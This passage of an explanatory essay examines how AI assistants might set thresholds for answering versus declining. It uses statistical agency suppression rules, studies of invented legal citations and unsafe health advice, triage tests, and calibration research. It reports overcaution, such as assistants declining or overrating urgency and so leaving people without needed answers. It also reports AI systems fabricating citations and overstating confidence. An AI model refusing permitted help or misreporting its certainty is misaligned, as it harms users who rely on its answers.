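The new measure still has part of the old problem, because relative width also divides by the estimate. The 5-point rule reduces the problem by exempting very narrow intervals from the relative test, but it also means that a tiny difference in width can decide whether an estimate is published. An estimated 0.9% of Asian children had elevated blood pressure, with an interval 5.1 points wide. Under the standard, that figure is suppressed because the interval is more than five times as wide as the estimate. NCHS could have published it if the interval had been a tenth of a point narrower.

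One estimate that passes the publication standard is based on a single person. In a survey of fathers who lived with their young children, one of the 587 fathers aged 35 to 44 had not played with them at all in the previous four weeks. The weighted estimate is 0.04%, with an interval from zero to 0.70%. Reporting it as "under 1%" would serve readers better.

NCHS still uses the relative standard error for means, such as average blood pressure. It identifies a mean as unreliable if its relative standard error is 30% or more.

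### Exceptions, footnotes and merged groups

In reports where people examine each estimate individually, an NCHS analyst can ask to publish a percentage that fails the standard. The analyst has to justify including it, for example by arguing that it matters to the subject and that the report has room to explain its uncertainty. The analyst and the clearance official then decide together, and if they publish the figure, they add a footnote identifying it as unreliable.

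To save time on a large report, the clearance official may have a computer suppress every estimate that would otherwise need review, including zeros. The same figure may therefore appear with a footnote in a short report but be missing from a large one.

That difference is defensible, because an estimate that misleads in a bare table may be harmless when published with its interval and a sentence of explanation. It also suggests that an assistant's threshold for declining should depend on where its answer will go. The assistant can write "probably about 5%, but the survey was small" in a paragraph, but usually not in a spreadsheet cell.

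Agencies can also make an estimate reliable by merging groups or years. Suppose the survey that found 5 cases in 100 people gets the same result the next year. The two years together give 10 cases in 200 people, and the interval's width is about 132% of the estimate, slightly over the limit. A third such year gives 15 in 300 and reduces the width to about 106%, so the analyst can publish 5% as a three-year average.

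The merged figure measures something different, though. If the true share had risen from 3% to 7% over those years, an average of 5% would conceal the change. Merging a small ethnic group into "other" similarly conceals that group's results, which disadvantages people who already appear in few tables. Parker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that analysts consider merging when they plan a report, even if the detailed estimates would pass, because merged estimates are less uncertain.

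### Rates and counts

Rates need a different test from percentages. A percentage of people can't exceed 100, but hospital visits can exceed one per person because the same person can go several times. Agencies also express rates in different units, such as deaths per 100,000 people or infant deaths per 1,000 births, so a limit of 5 points would have no fixed meaning.

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only the relative width of the confidence interval. NCHS publishes a rate if the numerator and denominator each have a sample size of at least 10 and the 95% confidence interval is no wider than 160% of the estimate. In a complex survey, the effective sample sizes must also be at least 10, and NCHS again reviews any rate with fewer than 8 degrees of freedom. Counts follow the same rule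 without the denominator requirement. CDC, which includes NCHS, has applied the standard to deaths since data year 2023.

The minimum used to be higher. For births and deaths, NCHS required at least 20 events. For its surveys of health care visits, it had a "30/30 rule", under which it suppressed a rate based on fewer than 30 sampled visits and flagged one with a relative standard error above 30%.

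NCHS assumes that chance variation in yearly births and deaths follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard error is the square root of the count. The relative standard error is about 22% for 20 deaths and 32% for 10, so the new minimum allows noticeably noisier rates. A rate based on 15 deaths would be marked "unreliable" in the CDC database described earlier, but it meets the minimum count in the 2023 standard.

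Any simple death rate that meets the minimum count also meets the 160% limit on relative width. With 10 deaths, the interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4, a relative width of 136%. In surveys, the width limit can exclude estimates that meet the minimum count. In simulations modelled on a survey of doctors' offices, a relative width of 160% corresponded to as many as 30 sampled visits.

NCHS requires a minimum count as well as limiting the interval's width because an interval can understate the uncertainty. In the simulations, small samples usually produced wide intervals, which the width test would catch, but in some cases the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. A rule based on understated uncertainty will let through estimates that it should stop.

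### How other agencies draw the line

Statistics Canada's *Quality level guidelines*, an archived table for people who make their own estimates from one of its surveys, grades estimates by relative standard error. An estimate is acceptable and needs no warning if its relative standard error is at most 16.5%. It is marginal from 16.6% to 33.3%, and gets the letter M with a caution about its high level of error. It is unacceptable above 33.3%, or if the sample is under 30. The agency recommends withholding unacceptable estimates, but a user who releases one anyway should add the letter U and a warning that conclusions based on it will be "unreliable, and most likely invalid".

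These bands reverse the NCHS decision on two of the four worked cases. The estimate of 20 out of 40 has a relative standard error of 16% and would need no warning, although its confidence interval covers a third of the range from 0 to 100%. The estimate of 8 out of 2,000 has a relative standard error of 35% and would be unacceptable.

The minimum sample size also varies within the agency. Statistics Canada's *Quality level guidelines based on the CV of a particular estimate*, written for a different survey, uses the same percentage bands but requires only six people, a minimum it attributes to confidentiality. An estimate from 20 people with a relative standard error of 25% is marginal under these guidelines but unacceptable under the earlier ones.

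The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found even more variety when it compared how its own teams treated estimates from two British household surveys of employment. The population statistics team would have suppressed a figure based on 20 respondents, the policy evidence team would have published it with shading to indicate lower quality, and the regional economics team would have published it with no mark. When answering questions from Parliament, the labour market division suppressed any estimate with a relative standard error above 20%. The ONS found no clear reason for the inconsistency.

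It recommended that ONS treat all of them the same way, publishing any figure based on at least three people, the minimum for confidentiality, and shading those based on 25 or fewer. The cut-off of 25 is the design effect, which ONS took as 1, divided by the square of the highest acceptable relative standard error: 1/0.2² = 25. For a version of the survey that follows the same people over time, the design effect is about 1.1, so the cut-off is 27.

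A reader can apply this rule without knowing any statistics, and no figure is withheld just for being imprecise. But the rule depends only on the number of people counted. A group of 8 people would get the same shading in a sample of 2,000 as in a sample of 40, even though the larger sample would give a much narrower range for the group's share of the population.

Latin American offices also set different limits and attach different warnings to estimates that exceed them. In *Quality criteria for the publication of estimates from Household Surveys*, a presentation from the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC), Gutiérrez lists some of these warnings, which range from "use with caution" to "very random values, poor estimate". Some offices don't publish the figure at all.

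ECLAC's 2020 thresholds are stricter than those of NCHS. They include a relative standard error of at most 20%, a sample of at least 100, an effective sample of at least 68, and at least 50 people in the sample with the characteristic being measured. None of the four worked cases meets all of these. The last threshold is especially hard to meet for rare characteristics, because a survey would need 12,500 people to find 50 with a characteristic that 0.4% of them have.

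ECLAC also uses a logarithmic version of the relative standard error, meant to avoid penalising estimates close to zero. For a proportion of one half or less, it is the ordinary relative standard error divided by −ln(p). This reduces the figure for 8 of 2,000 from 35% to about 6%, and raises the figure for 20 of 40 from 16% to about 23%. ECLAC's limit is 17.5%, so the rare condition passes this test and the 50% estimate fails. The NCHS standard produces the same two results by a different method.

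Gutiérrez also shows how one national office set its minimum sample sizes. It wanted at least 15 sampled areas with 10 households in each, or 150 households. The survey's average design effect was 2.5, so the minimum effective sample was 150/2.5 = 60. This calculation is based on how the office conducts its fieldwork and does not establish how precise an estimate its readers need.

In the United States, the Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard F1* sets criteria for a whole publication rather than for each figure. If most of the key estimates have a relative standard error above 30%, the publication must state this, advise caution and explain why the bureau is releasing the data anyway. One acceptable explanation is that readers may find it useful to know that a value is extremely high or low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lets each of its programmes set its own criteria.

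The Census Bureau's stated policy is to release available data unless doing so would breach confidentiality. This relies on readers to act on warnings about the data. Researchers who understand standard errors can probably do that, but someone who copies one number into a slide may leave out the warning. An AI assistant's users are more like the person making the slide, which is a reason to state any doubt in the same sentence as the answer.

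### Errors that the rules don't measure

Every limit on an interval or a standard error addresses only sampling error, the chance that the people selected differ from everyone else. Parker and colleagues state that their standards don't address measurement error or nonresponse, either of which can distort an estimate much more than sampling error.

Suppose 20% of adults have some condition, and a survey contacts 10,000 adults. Illness makes it harder to take part, so only 30% of those with the condition respond, compared with 60% of the others. The survey gets 600 people with the condition and 4,800 without it, so it estimates that 11.1% of adults have the condition, with an interval of about 10.3% to 12.0%. The estimate easily passes the NCHS standard but is wrong by almost half. Contacting ten times as many people would only narrow the interval around the same wrong figure. Similarly, if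 an assistant gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, its consistency rules out random variation but not a repeated mistake.

Some agencies do set limits for these problems. The Census Bureau considers it a serious quality issue if a survey's response rate is below 60%, the response rate on a key question is below 70%, or coverage of an important group is below 70%. The invented survey would fail, with a response rate of 54%. But a low response rate is only a warning sign. It would not have biased the survey's estimate if sick and healthy people had been equally likely to respond, and the bureau waives the limits when a study shows that the bias is acceptable.

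Statisticians usually can't calculate the bias from the survey alone, because they would need to know about the people who didn't answer. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Approaches to presenting uncertainty in the statistical system* (2022) uses the example of UK net migration. Statisticians can give a range for the estimate if they assume the sample is representative, but they have to describe in words how they collected the data and which groups may be missing.

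In October 2023, ONS stopped publishing its headline employment and unemployment estimates from the Labour Force Survey because too few people were taking part for it to trust the results. It used tax and benefit records to estimate recent changes until the survey figures returned in February 2024. The routine cut-off of 25 respondents would not have blocked the survey estimates, since each was still based on thousands of people. Staff had to notice that the survey had deteriorated and decide to withhold the figures.

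The numerical limits are also largely conventions. Agencies allow relative standard errors of up to 20%, 30% or 33.3%, and Gutiérrez cites a textbook by Särndal and colleagues that says a statistician might consider 9% unacceptable. NCHS justified its minimum of 10 events partly on the grounds that it gives a relative standard error close to the 30% NCHS had used in the past. It also ran simulations, but those tested whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should, which doesn't determine how wide an interval is too wide.

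That would depend on how serious a mistake would be for the person using the figure, which none of these limits takes into account. If 8 of 2,000 patients had a dangerous reaction to a drug, an agency applying the limits would make the same decision about publishing that figure for a hospital considering whether to keep prescribing the drug as for a newspaper that wanted a fact for a sidebar.

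## What wrong answers and missing answers cost people

A developer who wants an assistant's threshold for answering to reflect the harm a wrong answer does has to compare that harm with the harm of giving no answer. Wrong answers are easier to document. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief writes a decision about it, but someone who gets no answer and gives up usually leaves no record.

### Invented court cases and errors that are harder to find

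In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

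The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Some of it may reflect delays in finding cases. The database now has 1,390 cases from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and 944 from earlier years. But it held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If these counts are comparable, Charlotin found more than 200 of the older decisions after 2025 ended, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

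Charlotin thinks the total is modest, and for invented cases that seems fair. Anyone can catch one by looking up the citation, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers a free tool for this. Other mistakes are harder to catch. Someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the point, and a lawyer normally needs a paid service to find out that a later court overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client can tell that a brief has conceded something it didn't need to, and Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes make this mistake.

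Errors of this kind may be replacing the obvious ones. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Connecting a model to real documents doesn't prevent these errors. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

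An assistant can more reasonably offer a doubtful answer when the user can check it in a minute, but only if the user does check. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who had cited an invented case, promised the court that it wouldn't happen again, and ended the next sentence with citations to nonexistent cases.

Unchecked errors also reach people who never used an assistant. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction. Yin chose references because they are unusually easy to verify. Nobody has a comparable count of real papers cited for claims they don't contain, so the best statistics on AI errors cover the errors that are easiest to catch.

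### Wrong answers about health

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3.

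When Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but they left things out. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because the reader has nothing to check. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, gives other examples, including replies that omitted emergency precautions about miscarriage.

One man's case can't show how common such harm is, and surveys can show it only partly. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary, but people can only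 report unsafe advice if they recognise it.

Often they don't. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge invented chatbot replies about five health problems. For each of the five inaccurate replies, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that the advice was accurate. Participants also rejected some good advice, and 30% disagreed with an accurate reply about a child's fever. (The researchers decided for themselves which replies were accurate, without a clinician.)

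*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether people can use what a chatbot gives them. In it, 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do. Some participants had one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, less often than the group without chatbots. The groups did about equally well at deciding what the patient should do.

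Much of the information got lost between the person and the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out symptoms the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But an assistant that lists several possibilities and leaves the user to choose relies on a skill that these users mostly lacked.

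Newer tools can also misjudge urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on 60 scenarios written by doctors, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

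That percentage depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six models underrated the urgency of emergency scenarios 17% of the time when given the original study's prompts. All those failures came from one asthma scenario, and a clinician who reviewed it doubted that emergency care was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The failure rate also changed with the output format, even when the medical advice stayed the same. The two studies don't settle the true rate, so a developer shouldn't base a threshold on either number.

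### People missing from official tables

People who are American Indian or Alaska Native and report no other race make up about 1% of the US population. A proportional national survey of 5,000 people would include about 50 of them. If five had diabetes, the estimate would be 10%, with a confidence interval from 3.3% to 21.8%. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) would suppress the estimate because the interval's width is 185% of the estimate, well over the limit.

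A health department planning a diabetes clinic would find a blank cell, even though the survey had shown that the share was probably not 1% or 40%. Merging several years of data might bring the estimate within the limit, but the department would have to wait. The agency could instead deliberately survey more people from the group, but someone would have to decide in advance that this is worth the money.

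Small groups often have the greatest need for figures. The Washington State Department of Health's *Department of Health Agency Standards for Reporting Data with Small Numbers* (2018) notes that many health programmes serve small populations at the highest risk.

Parker described the debate within NCHS over whether to show imprecise estimates, and summarised the two attitudes as "Do not fully trust the data user" and "Trust the data user". The case for suppression is that infographics and social media posts often have no room for a standard error, so readers may misinterpret the number, and their mistakes can damage confidence in federal statistics. Researchers can still calculate nearly all the missing estimates from public data files, and may understand the results better for having done so. The case for publication is that an imprecise estimate can still be informative. Estimates for some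 small groups may never meet the usual standard, but people still have to make decisions about those groups.

The worry about misreading is reasonable. In a county where a disease kills five people in an average year, chance alone will produce two deaths or fewer in about one year in eight, and eight or more about as often. An official who sees two deaths followed by eight may look for a cause that doesn't exist. But leaving users to calculate the figure themselves mainly helps those with statistical training. A university team can analyse a federal data file, while a small clinic serving the missing group may have nobody who can.

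Publishing the figure with a warning may have little effect on how people use it. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it was tentative. This is weak evidence, because the survey couldn't separate the effects of wording, disclaimers and accuracy. Still, an interval is probably safer than a disclaimer, because anyone who copies "between 3% and 22%" also copies the uncertainty.

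Washington State's health department must normally withhold counts from one to nine to protect confidentiality, but the State Health Officer's office can approve exceptions when public concern is high or people need to protect themselves. This lets the state consider the harm of withholding a count. If people's need to protect themselves can justify some risk to privacy, it seems at least as good a reason to publish an imprecise figure with its interval.

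### Patients with inconclusive results

An inconclusive test result usually leads to more tests, most of which find nothing serious. At Kattoor and Kamal's rates, 400 to 500 of every 1,000 women with a borderline cervical result go on to a colposcopy, though only about one has cancer. The others may spend weeks wondering whether they have it. But some of their colposcopies find high-grade lesions that doctors can treat before they become cancer.

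The bladder scans described earlier show the same trade-off with a more dangerous disease. If the doctors had treated the inconclusive scans as negative, they would have missed 10 cancers. If they had used a camera to examine the bladder of every patient with an inconclusive scan, 101 people without cancer would have had an invasive procedure, about ten for each cancer found.

An inconclusive result can do harm beyond leaving the question unanswered, because a doctor still has to act on it somehow. But it is often better than a forced answer. A laboratory that had to call every borderline sample positive or negative would either send more healthy people for treatment or wrongly reassure more people who are ill.

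### When an assistant won't answer

When an assistant declines to answer, the user loses the value of the answer, less whatever they can get elsewhere. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. These are people's own judgements, but they suggest that an assistant that declined most health questions would also do some harm.

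In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the participants who used one. On average, they lost nothing by not having an answer from one of those older models. But they had time and an internet connection, and nobody was really ill.

Other people have fewer alternatives, and for many of them, being told to see a doctor is little help. Among recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey, 14% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. In households with incomes under $24,000, 32% cited the cost, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that 42% of people who asked AI about physical health, and 58% of those who asked about mental health, didn't follow up with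 a professional.

A complete, confident reply can also be too cautious. ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent scenarios in the Mount Sinai study, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. A needless appointment takes up an afternoon, and people without good insurance may also have to pay a large bill, or may learn to ignore the tool's advice.

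A user who gets no answer may try another assistant. If five assistants each independently decline a question 80% of the time, someone who tries all five has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer, and it will tend to come from the least cautious assistant. Declining therefore protects this user less than the developer might expect, unless the assistant also explains why the question is hard to answer reliably.

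The alternative source may also be poor. Researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, which all have links to stem cell treatment. The replies directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A referral to a clinic that sells the treatment may leave the user worse off than an answer of "I don't know".

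### Fewer errors overall, more for some groups

An assistant that declines more often can lower its overall error rate while its answers to some users become less reliable. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in earlier systems that classified images and text. One system looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. A patient with fluid but no tube may then get a confident "no fluid", and this may be a patient whom nobody has diagnosed yet. Raising the confidence threshold won't stop that answer, because the model gives it high confidence.

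Average accuracy rose on all five datasets that Jones and colleagues studied as the model declined more cases. For the group that started with the lowest accuracy, it fell on a set of celebrity photographs and went both up and down on three other datasets. On the fifth, which tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half the cases. But the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

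To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero and keeps the confident ones, both right and wrong. Suppose the margins in two groups of users follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The larger group, 90% of users, has a mean margin of 1. The smaller group has a mean of −0.25, because a misleading pattern often leads the model to wrong answers there. The table shows the results when the model answers only if its confidence is above 1.

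| | Larger group | Smaller group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate if it answers everything | 16% | 60% | 20% |
| Answer rate with the threshold | 52% | 33% | 50% |
| Error rate among answers with the threshold | 4% | 68% | 9% |

The smaller group gets fewer answers, and more of those answers are wrong. A developer who checks only the last column sees the error rate fall by more than half. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including these, a higher threshold helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and hurts one that starts below it.

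Training models to do well on the worst-off group before letting them decline anything was more successful. Accuracy for that group then rose consistently as the models answered less. This training requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to, and developers often can't know this about an assistant's users.

The systems in these experiments chose from a few fixed labels, so the figures don't carry over to assistants that write free text. But the same mechanism could affect those assistants wherever a common pattern is wrong for a minority. If most places allow 30 days to appeal an eviction, an assistant may confidently tell a tenant "30 days" where the limit is ten. Raising the confidence required to answer would mainly remove low-confidence answers to other tenants, so the developer has to check error rates separately for places with unusual rules.

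### Four questions compared

The harm from a wrong answer, the harm from no answer and the quality of the alternatives can all vary from question to question.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of no answer | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: "What year did this song come out?" | A lost point in a quiz | Mild annoyance | A web search, in seconds |
| Drug dose: "How much of this painkiller can I give my four-year-old?" | Too much may poison the child; too little leaves the child in pain | A delay while the parent finds the dose | The package leaflet or a pharmacist, usually within minutes |
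| Legal deadline: "How long do I have to appeal my eviction?" | A date that is too late may cost the tenant the home; one that is too early causes a rush | The tenant may miss the deadline while looking for help | The court's notice or office, or a lawyer if the tenant can get one |
| Emergency symptom: "One side of my face has gone numb and my arm is weak. Should I wait?" | False reassurance may lead to death or disability; a false alarm costs a trip to hospital | The user may wait, with the same result as false reassurance | The emergency services, at once, if the user knows to call |

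Neither a guess nor silence does much harm on the trivia question. A wrong dose can do serious harm, but the right one is probably printed on the box, so the assistant loses little by sending the parent there. The eviction question is harder, because a tenant without a lawyer may have nobody else to ask. If the assistant can't tell which of two deadlines applies, it can give the earlier one and tell the tenant to confirm it with the court, since filing early is much safer than filing late.

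In an emergency, giving no answer may be the worst response. If a user might be having a stroke, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance before it asks questions or adds caveats. Even a modest chance of a stroke justifies the call, so the assistant can be sure of this advice while being very unsure of the diagnosis. Developers also can't assume that a built-in emergency notice will work. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but the Mount Sinai researchers found that its alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described a plan for self-harm.

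## Setting the threshold for an AI assistant

A developer who can roughly quantify the harm of a wrong answer and the harm of no answer can calculate a threshold with a few lines of algebra. Applying the threshold is harder, because the assistant has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining costs d points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

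p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Declining always earns −d. The assistant should therefore answer when p(1 + L) − L is greater than −d, which rearranges to

p > (L − d) / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. If declining costs nothing, it simplifies to L/(1 + L).

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold if declining is free | Threshold if declining costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
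| 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 84% |
| 19 | 95% | 92% |

The harm from declining affects the threshold most when a wrong answer does little harm. In the table, it lowers the threshold by 30 percentage points when L is 1, but by only 3 when L is 19. If declining is as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always give its best answer. The user with a numb face and a weak arm is roughly in this position. The formula is Chow's rule in different units, with (1 + d)/(1 + L) as the penalty for a rejection.

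Some tests reward abstention instead of penalising errors. They give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher average score only if p is above t. Kalai and colleagues show that the two schemes are equivalent. If t = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from every score leaves 0.25 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −0.75 for an error. Dividing by 0.25 turns these into 1, 0 and −3. Neither step changes which choice has the higher average score, so a reward of 0.75 for abstaining creates the same incentive as an error penalty of 3. In general, the equivalent error penalty is L = t/(1 − t).

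A model that has been told the threshold can still answer too often. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring scheme to 4,326 short factual questions and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at L = 3 and L = 9, all four were so overconfident that they finished with negative scores, and each would have done better by declining every question.

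### Why laboratories use two thresholds

For an open-ended question, an assistant needs only one threshold, on the probability that its answer is correct. A yes-or-no question can need two, because the two possible mistakes may do different amounts of harm. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A false "yes" might deserve a penalty L of 19, and a false "no" a penalty of 1. If declining carries no penalty, the assistant should say yes when the probability that the combination is safe is above 95%, say no when it is below 50%, and refer the user to a pharmacist in between.

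Laboratories have the same problem, but they start from a measured level instead of a probability. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) compares three published methods for placing the two cut-offs. One example uses creatine kinase, an enzyme in the blood, to identify women who carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The data cover 75 carriers and 134 non-carriers, and the carriers tend to have higher levels.

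In the most widely used method, TG-ROC (two-graph receiver operating characteristic), the laboratory first chooses a sensitivity and specificity, often 95%. At 95%, it sets the lower cut-off so that 5% of carriers fall below it, and the upper cut-off so that 5% of non-carriers fall above it. Results between the two are inconclusive.

In the grey zone method, a doctor estimates how common a condition is among similar patients, then decides how probable the condition must be to rule it in and how improbable to rule it out. Bayes' theorem gives the likelihood ratios that would move the initial estimate to each of these two probabilities, and those ratios determine the test's cut-offs.

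The uncertain interval method starts at the level where the curves for carriers and non-carriers cross. It extends the range outwards from there to include results that separate the two groups little better than chance. In this example, Landsheer set the sensitivity and specificity within the range at 0.6.

| Method | Inconclusive results | Accuracy of the other results | Correct results as a share of all women |
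|---|---|---|---|
| TG-ROC | 53% | 89% | 42% |
| Grey zone | 42% | 89% | 51% |
| Uncertain interval | 20% | 85% | 68% |

A single cut-off would have classified all the women with 83% accuracy. TG-ROC therefore left more than half the results unclassified to gain 6 percentage points of accuracy.

It also missed its target of 95% specificity, reaching only 86% among the women who got a definite result. About 65% of non-carriers had inconclusive results, so the 5% above the upper cut-off made up a seventh of the 35% with a definite result. A developer can make the same mistake with an assistant. Suppose it would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and 600 right. If a threshold stops 95% of the wrong answers and 500 of the right ones, 20 wrong answers and 100 right ones remain, so one answer in six is still wrong.

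The grey zone method is the most useful model for an assistant because it considers how serious each kind of mistake is. Coste and Pouchot, who proposed it, applied it to iron deficiency in children. They would rule the condition out only if its probability was below 0.1%, because missing a case could be serious, but would rule it in at 70%, because treatment has few side effects. If declining carries no penalty, these limits correspond to an L of 999 for a false "no" and about 2.3 for a false "yes". The blood test was too weak to meet either limit for 88% of the children, who fell in the grey zone.

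A small increase in the required accuracy can produce many more inconclusive results. *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217* reports on a blood marker for Alzheimer's disease. With cut-offs set at 95% sensitivity and specificity, 27% of people had an intermediate result. With cut-offs set at 97.5%, about 61% did.

### Estimating the probability that an answer is right

The simplest way to estimate p is to ask the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model received a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer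 with internet access. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser.

Stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that turned out to be well posed and still open, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). It still did better where it was more confident, solving 4 of the 17 problems it had given a chance of 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

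A developer can correct this kind of overconfidence by recalibrating, which means replacing each probability the model states with the share of graded questions it answers correctly when it states that probability. In this case, "75% or more" would become about 24%. A mathematician who wanted at least an even chance of success would then attempt none of the problems. One who could make only 17 attempts would still know which problems to try first.

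Recalibration doesn't help if the stated confidence hardly varies. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for a percentage give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** A developer can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answer changes. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. This raised all four models' scores at every error penalty. With L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

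The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer models reason at length before answering, which may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models made fewer mistakes with it on, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match.

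Effective sample size shows how little the repetition adds. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for repeated answers, which is the same as for people sampled from one neighbourhood. If k answers have a correlation of c, they carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, ten answers would be equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent answers, and a thousand would be equivalent to just under 2.

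Real correlations between a model's repeated judgements can be higher. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each of 150 answers ten times. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking a model again therefore mostly measures how consistent its answers are.

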